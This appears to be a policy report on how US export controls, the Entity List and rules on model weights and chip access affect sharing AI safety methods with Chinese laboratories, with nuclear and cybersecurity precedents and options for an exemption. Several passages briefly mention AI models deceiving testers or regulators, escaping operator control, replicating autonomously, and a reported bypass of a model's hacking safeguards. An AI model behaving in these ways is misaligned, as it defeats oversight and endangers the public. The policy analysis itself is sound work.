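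The exclusion can apply before publication. A researcher may send a manuscript, algorithm or dataset to a foreign co-author, a journal editor or the organisers of an open conference, provided the researcher intends to make it public if it is accepted. Two teams can therefore exchange drafts of a joint safety paper without a licence, even if the journal later rejects it.

A related exclusion covers *fundamental research*, research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. The exclusion protects much university work on AI safety, including work by Chinese students in the United States.

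The fundamental research exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. If a company lends a university its unpublished model for a safety study, the paper may be excluded while the model remains subject to the EAR. If a researcher decides to keep some of the results private, those results also become subject to the EAR.

This is a particular problem for safety research. Researchers often withhold a test because developers could train their models on the answers, or because the questions themselves would help someone do harm. Withholding the test is responsible, but it makes the test subject to export control, while a researcher who posted everything online would not need a licence.

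BIS generally does not control published material, but it has made exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files that a machine can use directly to produce a gun. It could try to add an exception for AI models or tests, though restricting publication would raise free speech questions in the United States.

### The Entity List and Chinese safety research

Adding an organisation to the Entity List commonly extends the licence requirement to ordinary EAR99 items, and officials review many applications with a presumption of denial. Representatives of several departments, including Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, decide who goes on the list. They can add an organisation by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

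In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit research institute, to the Entity List for allegedly helping to develop advanced AI for China's military. BAAI also works on AI safety. In March 2024 it helped convene a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. These include autonomous replication and deceiving regulators, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

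Another example is Zhipu AI, which develops large language models. It signed the company safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. SenseTime, which has published work on AI governance, has been on the list since 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. The additions of early 2025 did not include Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI, two other Chinese organisations active in AI safety, but listings can change, so an exporter would have to check the current list.

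A listing does not forbid Americans to meet a laboratory's scientists or write a paper with them. If the two sides exchange only published work and drafts they mean to publish, the EAR does not cover the exchange, so the listing does not restrict it. Receiving ideas from BAAI is not an export. But an American scientist would need a licence to send BAAI an unpublished testing tool, and perhaps to explain how it worked.

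In September 2025 BIS also applied its restrictions on listed organisations to foreign organisations they own by 50 per cent or more, but it then suspended the change until 9 November 2026. Unless BIS extends the suspension, an unlisted start-up could face the same restrictions as its listed parent after that date. An American safety researcher might have no easy way to find out who owns the start-up.

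### Model weights from January 2025 to December 2026

In the last weeks of the Biden administration, BIS issued a series of rules on chips and AI. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes them as an effort to expand and refine earlier controls. One of the rules, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was the first to control model weights. It created a control-list entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the largest models, and it exempted openly published weights.

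The rule also covered models trained abroad. If a foreign company trained such a model on chips that BIS controlled, the weights became subject to the EAR wherever the company sent them. They remained controlled even if the model was fine-tuned or compressed to run on cheaper hardware. A small safety classifier trained from scratch would have been far below the threshold, but one made by fine-tuning a very large model might have been controlled.

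In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not remove it from the regulations. The provision on foreign-trained weights was still in the text on BIS's website in August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, describes a "lack of clarity" in this period about which parts of the rule still applied.

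A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the entry for model weights and the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

As of December 2026, the control list has no entry for the weights of advanced models. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR, presumably as EAR99, so sending them to a listed laboratory requires a licence. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a particular company by notifying it directly.

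### The June directive on two models

The government had already used export controls against particular models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against use for hacking. The company considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

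The order applied to people inside the United States as well as abroad. Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes the company as saying that the order included "foreign national Anthropic employees". While the order was in force, a foreign researcher could not lawfully use the models to investigate the weakness that had worried the government. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department soon lifted the controls and access began returning on 1 July.

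Before the June order, BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. By that reasoning, ordinary use of a model over the internet should not export the model either, because the user receives answers but not the weights. The order suggests that officials now take a broader view, at least for models they consider dangerous. It remains unclear whether an American company could let a Chinese safety team probe an equally capable model.

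### Renting chips for safety tests

The November 2026 rule is mainly about *remote access*, in which a company uses chips in someone else's data centre. BIS (2026) announced that the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will give companies headquartered in China or certain other countries more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

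BIS adds up the access of all the companies covered by the rule at one data centre, or at several linked ones. A safety team that rented thirty such chips for a test would be far below the limit on its own, but its project could still come under the rule because of other Chinese customers it didn't know about.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) identifies a notable exception to this requirement for commercial systems that rank or recommend content, products or services. The exception covers a Chinese online shop's recommendations but not a Chinese laboratory's tests of a model for dangerous behaviour. BIS may have had good reasons for leaving testing out, since the same chips could train the model. Still, the exception shows that BIS can write rules based on how the chips are used.

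WilmerHale also questions whether BIS had the legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend its powers to this kind of access, but Congress has not passed it. A bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would go much further by banning Americans from AI research with Chinese organisations. This could stop even a joint paper that the EAR does not currently restrict.

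### Controls on the Chinese side

A Chinese laboratory also has to consider its own government's rules. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In 2020 it added several AI technologies, including personalised recommendation based on data analysis and some kinds of speech recognition. A technique for testing whether a language model deceives its users does not obviously fit those entries. China also requires official security reviews before organisations send certain important data abroad, which could delay sharing records about an accident.

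American permission would therefore not be enough for a two-way exchange. These rules mainly restrict what Chinese laboratories send out, so they are less of an obstacle when an American laboratory offers help and asks for nothing in return.

### Four transfers to a Chinese laboratory

The table shows how the EAR applies to four kinds of help as of December 2026. It assumes that both recipients are civilian laboratories in China, that the listing covers everything subject to the EAR, and that BIS has not sent the exporter a special notice. *Interpretability* is the study of how a model works internally. A *safety classifier* is a model that screens questions or answers for dangerous content.

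| What the American side shares | Unlisted laboratory | Listed laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Published interpretability paper | Free | Free |
| Unpublished safety-classifier weights | Free in most cases, as EAR99 | Licence needed |
| Private test set on biological weapons | Unclear: licence needed if it contains controlled technology | Licence needed in most cases |
| Engineer's advice | Free in most cases | Unclear: free if limited to published information, licence needed if it reveals unpublished technology |

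The EAR do not apply to the paper, whoever reads it, but they may apply when an American author answers a listed laboratory's questions about it. Explaining a published equation should be safe, but describing experiments that the company chose to keep private may release technology.

Whether the classifier can be exported depends on who receives it. The weights may be harmless and useful only for blocking requests, but the EAR have no category for protective software. Publishing the weights would free them from these controls for both laboratories, but it would also let attackers study the classifier and find requests it fails to block.

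A test set on biological weapons is the hardest case. It might contain only questions about textbook facts, or it might include expert answers that explain how to produce a dangerous pathogen. The control list covers technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, and exporting it to China requires a licence even if the recipient is unlisted. The exporter would therefore have to check each question and answer. A similar set about nuclear weapons could contain Restricted Data, in which case the Atomic Energy Act would also apply.

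Encryption is only a partial solution. Under the EAR, sending or storing technology with end-to-end encryption is not an export if the encryption meets certain technical standards and the exporter does not intentionally store the technology in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. An encrypted test set on a server in Beijing would therefore not qualify. The American side could keep the test set in the United States and send the questions to the Chinese model over the internet, but the Chinese laboratory would then see the questions, though not the answers.

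Suppose a Chinese engineer proposes a way of detecting deception in a model, and her American colleague tells her not to bother. His advice resembles the negative guidance that France sought on its warheads. Even advice this brief may be an export of technology if he knows from his company's private tests that the method fails, but if he read that in a journal, he has released nothing that the EAR cover.

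Older guidance makes the rule look broader than it is now. University of Pittsburgh's *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)* defines technology to include "technical assistance" such as training and consulting, but BIS rewrote the definition in 2016 to focus on information. A consultant who helps a listed laboratory organise its testing team may therefore release no technology, although it is often hard to separate a skill from the information behind it.

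### How the rules compare with nuclear law

| Question | Article I of the NPT | Atomic Energy Act | EAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a safety purpose matter? | No exception for safety | Only for a few subjects, such as accounting for weapons | No general exception, though officials may consider it when deciding on a licence |
| Does the recipient's status matter? | Yes, the ban on assistance covers only non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes, an ally can receive far more | Yes, through its country, listing, ownership and intended use |
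| Does publication free the method? | Not expressly | Only if officials declassify it first | Usually, and the owner can decide to publish |
| Who can give permission? | No government alone | The President, with review by Congress for most military sharing | BIS, by granting a licence or changing the rules |

None of the three sets of rules has a general exception for safety, and the reasons are similar. RAND's commentary on AI notes that many safety techniques can also make a system more capable. In its examples, training a model on human ratings can instil any government's preferred values, and a developer could use tests of hacking ability to teach a model to hack. Discoveries in interpretability have occasionally led to more efficient model designs. A general exception for anything called safety would permit sharing some of this work, just as an exception for warhead safety would permit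 sharing advice on shaping a bomb's core.

The comparison is limited because safer explosives are part of a warhead, while many AI tests only measure a finished system. A laboratory can learn that its model gives dangerous answers without learning how to build a better one. Such tests are more like a radiation detector at a port than a lock inside a warhead. The EAR do not make this distinction directly, but most tests are not on the control list, so unlisted recipients benefit from it in practice.

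Unlike the NPT, the EAR can also treat organisations in the same country differently. China has the most favourable status under the NPT and still could not get American locks for its nuclear weapons. Under the EAR, officials can restrict a laboratory with military ties but not a university in the same Chinese city, and they can change either one's status within weeks. The disadvantage is that a project can become unlawful halfway through if a partner is added to the Entity List.

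The nuclear and AI rules differ most on publication. An American weapon scientist who published a secret lock design would commit a crime, and the Kennedy administration could publicise only the idea of a coded lock. An AI company can usually free a whole working safety method from export controls by posting it online. The controls therefore mainly affect methods that become dangerous or useless once everyone has them, such as private tests and the details of how a safeguard fails.

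Permission is also easier to get, at least in principle. Sharing a classified lock design with China would have required action by Congress, but BIS could let BAAI have a test set just by approving an application. Neither Congress nor a treaty would require BIS to refuse.

### Prohibition and caution

The clearest legal prohibition on record is the June order that barred foreign researchers from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for less than three weeks. It targeted the models' abilities, not any safety method. There seems to be no public case of BIS refusing a licence for an AI safety method or punishing anyone for sharing one. Licence applications are usually confidential, though, so a refusal could have gone unreported.

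The evidence is stronger that organizations have restricted more than the law required. In May 2019, after the Commerce Department listed the Chinese company Huawei, the engineering society IEEE barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, once the department had clarified the rules. In June 2026, Anthropic was ordered to cut off foreign nationals but disabled the two models for every customer, saying it had to do so to be sure of complying. This was a practical response to a sudden order, but it denied access to lawful users, including Americans.

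Exporters have good reason to be cautious, because a deliberate violation of the EAR can bring up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. They can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a classification, but the regulations do not let them rely on either as a ruling that an item is subject to the EAR. Exporters planning a conversation about safety may need to know exactly that.

BIS has also interpreted old rules in ways that surprised companies. Many had thought they could rent chips abroad to Chinese customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now says an October 2023 rule already prohibited this, although the rule did not expressly mention it. A university lawyer aware of this may advise against a joint safety project even if the current text of the rules appears to allow it.

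Some reluctance to cooperate has little to do with law. RAND recommended that Americans consider avoiding technical cooperation with China and discuss topics such as risk management and incident reporting, because technical work could make Chinese AI more capable. It did not claim that the EAR prohibited such work. Chinese researchers may also distrust Americans because of the controls on chips. siliconranch, in *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog post defending those controls, concedes that they hamper cooperation in some ways but argues that it continues, partly because groups with no role in the controls lead it. The post mentions successful work on safety frameworks but gives no details, so it is weak evidence of how much the controls have harmed cooperation.

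## Exemptions that could let AI safety help through

Export law has hindered safety work before, in fields unrelated to nuclear weapons. After American satellite makers helped China investigate rocket crashes, Congress tightened the rules. When export controls got in the way of work on computer security and technical standards, the Commerce Department eventually wrote exemptions.

### Rocket failures in China

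In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite veered off course just after launch and crashed near a village. The crash killed six people, by the official Chinese count. Insurers wanted an outside review before they would cover the next launch, so the satellite's maker, Space Systems/Loral, led a committee of Western engineers that examined China's investigation. The committee gave the Chinese its preliminary report that May without a State Department licence. Another manufacturer, Hughes, had helped China study a January 1995 rocket failure, after a Commerce Department official cleared its findings for release.

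The State Department held that explaining why a satellite launcher failed fell under its own stricter rules for military technology. A launcher has much in common with a long-range missile, so the explanation may also make the missile more reliable. Loral settled in 2002 for $20 million, part of it to be spent on compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought the Hughes satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

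By then, Congress had already moved commercial satellites to the State Department's list of military goods, in its defence law for the 1999 budget year. The law also required Americans to get a licence before joining an investigation into the failed foreign launch of an American satellite. It settled which department decides, but gave engineers no quicker way to help after an accident. Satellite makers complained for years that the stricter list cost them foreign sales. In 2013, Congress let the President relax the controls for most countries, but not for China.

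An AI company could end up in Loral's position. To explain why a Chinese model deceived its testers, American engineers might have to discuss how its developers trained it, and their advice could help the developers build a more capable model as well as a more honest one.

### Controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members agreed to control tools and technology connected with *intrusion software*, which gets past a computer's defences. The law firm Steptoe notes that these agreements are political commitments rather than a binding treaty. The European Union adopted the new controls soon afterwards, but the United States, usually among the quickest to act, did not propose its version until May 2015.

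Security researchers and companies objected that the American proposal would also cover defensive work. Someone who finds a flaw in a program often has to prove it to the program's maker by sending code that exploits it, and an attacker could use the same code. According to Learn Export Compliance, companies also feared that the proposal would cover products that test a network by attacking it, and even antivirus programs that update themselves. BIS published answers to 32 common questions, which provoked further objections. In 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told the industry that the United States would not implement the 2013 controls and would try to renegotiate them.

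BSA (2017), a software industry association, wanted controls that "reach only their intended targets". Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws, took part in the negotiations from June 2016 as a technical expert and described them in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. In December 2017 the members published three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security later summarised:

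- They used the term "command and control" to aim the controls more precisely at malicious tools.
- They excluded technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- They excluded products that only provide basic software updates.

The exclusion for disclosure and response depends on what people are doing with the technology. Under the American definitions, it also depends on who receives the technology, since the definitions cover exchanges with people responsible for fixing the flaw or dealing with the incident. A researcher can therefore send dangerous code to the company that needs to repair its product, but cannot use the exclusion to sell the code to a spy agency.

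The new text removed the main threat to researchers, and Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed it. But the United States did not publish a rule putting it into effect until October 2021. That rule also created a *licence exception*, which lets exporters who meet set conditions export without applying for a licence. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* calls the controls complex and notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to publish extensive guidance. The questions in that guidance (BIS, 2022) show where exporters were still unsure. One is whether the exclusions cover routine sharing of information about flaws when no particular incident has occurred. Another concerns a researcher who privately sends an exploit to a foreign company and does not expect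 it to be published.

The 2017 exclusion would also do little for a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List. It removes technology from one entry on the control list, but the technology remains subject to the EAR, so the Entity List restrictions still apply.

### Standards meetings with Huawei

The Commerce Department ran into that problem after it put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei was helping to write the technical standards for mobile networks, and American engineers at the standards meetings risked making an illegal export if they explained an unpublished idea. If their companies kept quiet or stayed away, they would leave more of the decisions to Huawei.

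BIS issued a temporary licence that same month, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Department Removes Key Export Control Barriers for U.S. Industry Participants* (2024). It wrote broader rules in 2020 and 2022, but companies still found them too restrictive, and BIS revised them again in July 2024. In *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations* (2024), BIS said its aim was for export controls not to "impede the participation and leadership of U.S. companies" in legitimate standards work.

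The 2024 rule goes further than the Wassenaar exclusion. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024) explains that it removes certain technology and software from the EAR when someone releases them to develop a standard that is published or that the participants intend to publish. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2024) adds that this covers releases to every organisation on the Entity List. BIS needed four texts in five years to reach this exemption, which suggests that a narrow first exemption may not persuade cautious companies to take part.

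This rule may already permit some AI safety help. Suppose American engineers and BAAI, the listed Beijing institute, write a public standard for reporting AI accidents. The Americans could probably explain unpublished technology that the standard requires, if the rule covers that kind of technology. They could not use the rule to share a private test set, because a test that has to stay secret cannot go into a published standard.

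### What to share with a rival

The US National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, and one of its members, Jason Matheny, who later became president of RAND, proposed a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The term can mean a literal lock that keeps unauthorised people from running a model, or any protective invention that a country would want its rivals to have. A literal lock would share an awkward feature with nuclear Permissive Action Links, because its designer would have to know how the chips or software that run the model work.

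*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that countries could protect models less intrusively by agreeing on standards for securing model weights while each builds and conceals its own system. They already share standards for encryption in much the same way. The Kennedy administration did something similar when it publicised the idea of a coded lock but kept the circuit secret.

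The same paper compares four areas of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, reveal sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm. It rates *verification* (ways to check claims about an AI system) and *protocols* (written procedures and good practice) as easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared *infrastructure* (such as computing power and software tools) and *evaluations* (tests of what a model can do).

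Verification is relatively safe because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Two countries might develop a way to check how much computing power a company used to train a model, and neither would learn from it how to train a better one. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector might still see other things in a data centre, or one side might hide a flaw in the checking system so that it can cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing such systems in public and paying people who find flaws.

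Protocols reveal little because they mostly record what both sides already know, but a government can still push for standards that favour its own companies. Infrastructure is riskier because the computers that run a safety experiment can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations can involve state secrets, especially when they concern biological or nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues do not recommend avoiding infrastructure or evaluations, and some testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, is general enough to reveal little.

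In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Sheehan is more willing to share technical methods. He argues that if a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. He thinks the most valuable exchanges might be about testing for new dangers, such as a model that can design a pathogen or escape its operator's control. If that proves too risky, the two sides could discuss general approaches to testing.

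There is no agreed unit for measuring safety or capability, so officials could not apply Sheehan's percentages as a legal test. Officials who judged each technique separately could also miss the total gain in capability. If each shared technique made a model 2 per cent more capable and the gains multiplied, twenty of them would make it almost 50 per cent more capable. Sharing all twenty might still be worthwhile, since they would also make the model much safer.

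### The case for holding back

RAND also wants contact with Chinese experts, but it is more cautious than Sheehan. It considers the objection that China's researchers will find most of these methods themselves, and answers that even a lead of a few months could matter if AI development speeds up. This argument against sharing safety methods is weaker than it first appears, because withholding a method also leaves Chinese systems less safe until China discovers it. If that would take six months, the United States would lose at most six months of advantage by sharing the method. Whether that advantage or the added safety matters more depends on the method.

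Owners may also use a safer system in more dangerous settings. RAND compares safety methods to seatbelts and brakes, which let a driver go faster, and notes that officials had a similar worry about sharing PALs with Pakistan. A Chinese commander might trust a slightly more reliable AI system with military decisions that it still handles badly. As with Pakistan, this is a reason to consider how the recipient is likely to use a safety method, even if the method discloses nothing.

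A separate risk is that joint research could expose American defences. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of estimating how much damage AI hacking could do to a country's digital infrastructure, a study that might require each side to describe its own weak points. Details of how an American safeguard fails would be equally useful to an attacker. Chinese researchers who learned them could warn their own developers or look for the same weakness in American models. PAL designers similarly feared that details of their locks' weaknesses would help an attacker.

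These objections are strongest for private tests and for the faults of safeguards already in use, and weak for a shared accident-reporting form. RAND thinks the United States may learn something from cooperating on accident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The US and Chinese governments began official talks on AI while these proposals were circulating. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that at their Beijing summit in May 2026 they discussed a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. In September they held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (*China, US hold first dialogue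 on AI*, Global Times, 2026).

After President Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text, which says the dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and does not mention exchanging safety methods.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.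 Bessent also said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

The dialogue has produced promises about sharing methods, but no published method or change to the export rules. Even the incident channel is unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements left out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on which ones to pass on.

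The choice of negotiators may also limit what the dialogue can do. When the two countries met on AI in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings. Trade teams now lead, which is likely to steer the talks towards export controls, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

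### Five ways to write an exemption

An exemption for AI safety methods could take several forms. For each, the table shows who would decide whether a transfer qualifies and whether the exemption would help a Chinese laboratory on the Entity List.

| Form | Nearest precedent | Who decides | Would it cover a listed laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined list of methods | The subjects in section 144(d) of the Atomic Energy Act | BIS, in advance | Only if the text says so |
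| Purpose test | The 2017 Wassenaar exclusion and the 2024 standards rule | The exporter, with BIS able to object later | Yes on the standards model, usually no on the Wassenaar model |
| Licence exception | The 2021 exception for cybersecurity exports | The exporter, under BIS's conditions | Only if BIS says so expressly |
| Government channel | The 1994 warhead safety agreement with Russia | Both governments | Only if BIS also authorises the companies taking part |
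| Clause in an AI nonproliferation agreement | None in Article I of the NPT | The parties to the agreement | Only if the United States changes its own rules to match |

**A defined list** would give exporters the most certainty. BIS could name, for example, incident report formats, tools for checking how much computing power a company used, and classifiers that only block dangerous requests. But a method's uses can change after officials list it. Training a model on human ratings began largely as safety research and became a standard way to make commercial chatbots more useful, so listing it would have exempted much ordinary product development. Companies could exploit the list by lobbying to add their own products or by including capability research in a listed tool. Officials could also wrongly treat every method missing from the list as forbidden, although most AI safety methods can currently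 go to unlisted Chinese laboratories without a licence.

**A purpose test** adapts better to new methods because it depends on why people share something, but almost anyone can claim a safety purpose. Loral's engineers really were investigating an accident, so a test of purpose alone would have cleared a report that may have improved Chinese missiles. A tighter version, suggested by the Wassenaar text, would cover only information needed to fix a particular fault, and only if it goes to the people responsible for fixing it. An American company could then warn a Chinese developer that its model gives instructions for making a pathogen, but could not use the exemption for a general course on training models. A dishonest exporter could still send far more detail than the repair required. Prosecutors could also abuse the test by questioning a researcher's motives years after an exchange that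 seemed harmless at the time.

**A licence exception** can add conditions to a purpose test. BIS could require the exporter to keep records, exclude military laboratories, and forbid the recipient to pass the method on. Similarly, the law firm DLA Piper (2021) notes that BIS can ask companies for information when they use the 2021 cybersecurity rule's exclusions. Such information would let officials watch for small capability gains that add up over several transfers, which a case-by-case judgement would miss. For unpublished methods, a licence exception is probably the best choice, provided it expressly covers civilian projects at listed laboratories. A front company could abuse it by posing as the civilian recipient, and an American company could split a sensitive transfer into several that look harmless. BIS could also withdraw the exception at short notice to put pressure on Beijing, which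 would leave joint projects unable to continue.

**A government channel** suits information too dangerous to publish or to leave to companies, such as the results of biological weapons tests. Officials could decide how much to reveal, as they did in the warhead exchange with Russia, and could mark it as sensitive. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Either side could also use the channel to spy, by asking questions meant to reveal what the other can detect, or to offer safety measures in return for concessions on chips. Sheehan thinks Americans should reject such an offer, because a government that adopts safety measures only as a concession will not carry them out properly.

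**A safety-assistance clause** would have to be part of a new agreement, and Sheehan doubts that the two countries could reach a binding one now. Article I of the NPT never mentions safety, but the drafters of a new agreement could exempt help whose main effect is to prevent accidents or unauthorised use, unless it would materially increase what the recipient's systems can do. They would also need to say whether the clause covers a country that has already built a system the agreement forbids. The NPT's drafters made no clear provision for countries in that position, such as Pakistan.

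A government could abuse the clause by building a forbidden system and then asking for help to make it safe, or by helping an ally with the system itself and calling it safety assistance. The parties could require advance notice of all such help so that others can object. They could also limit help to measures outside the model, such as guarding the building that houses it, similar to the fences the United States paid for in Pakistan. A stricter clause would bar all help to a country that broke the agreement. This would remove the reward for cheating but also withhold safety methods from the developers most likely to have ignored safety rules.
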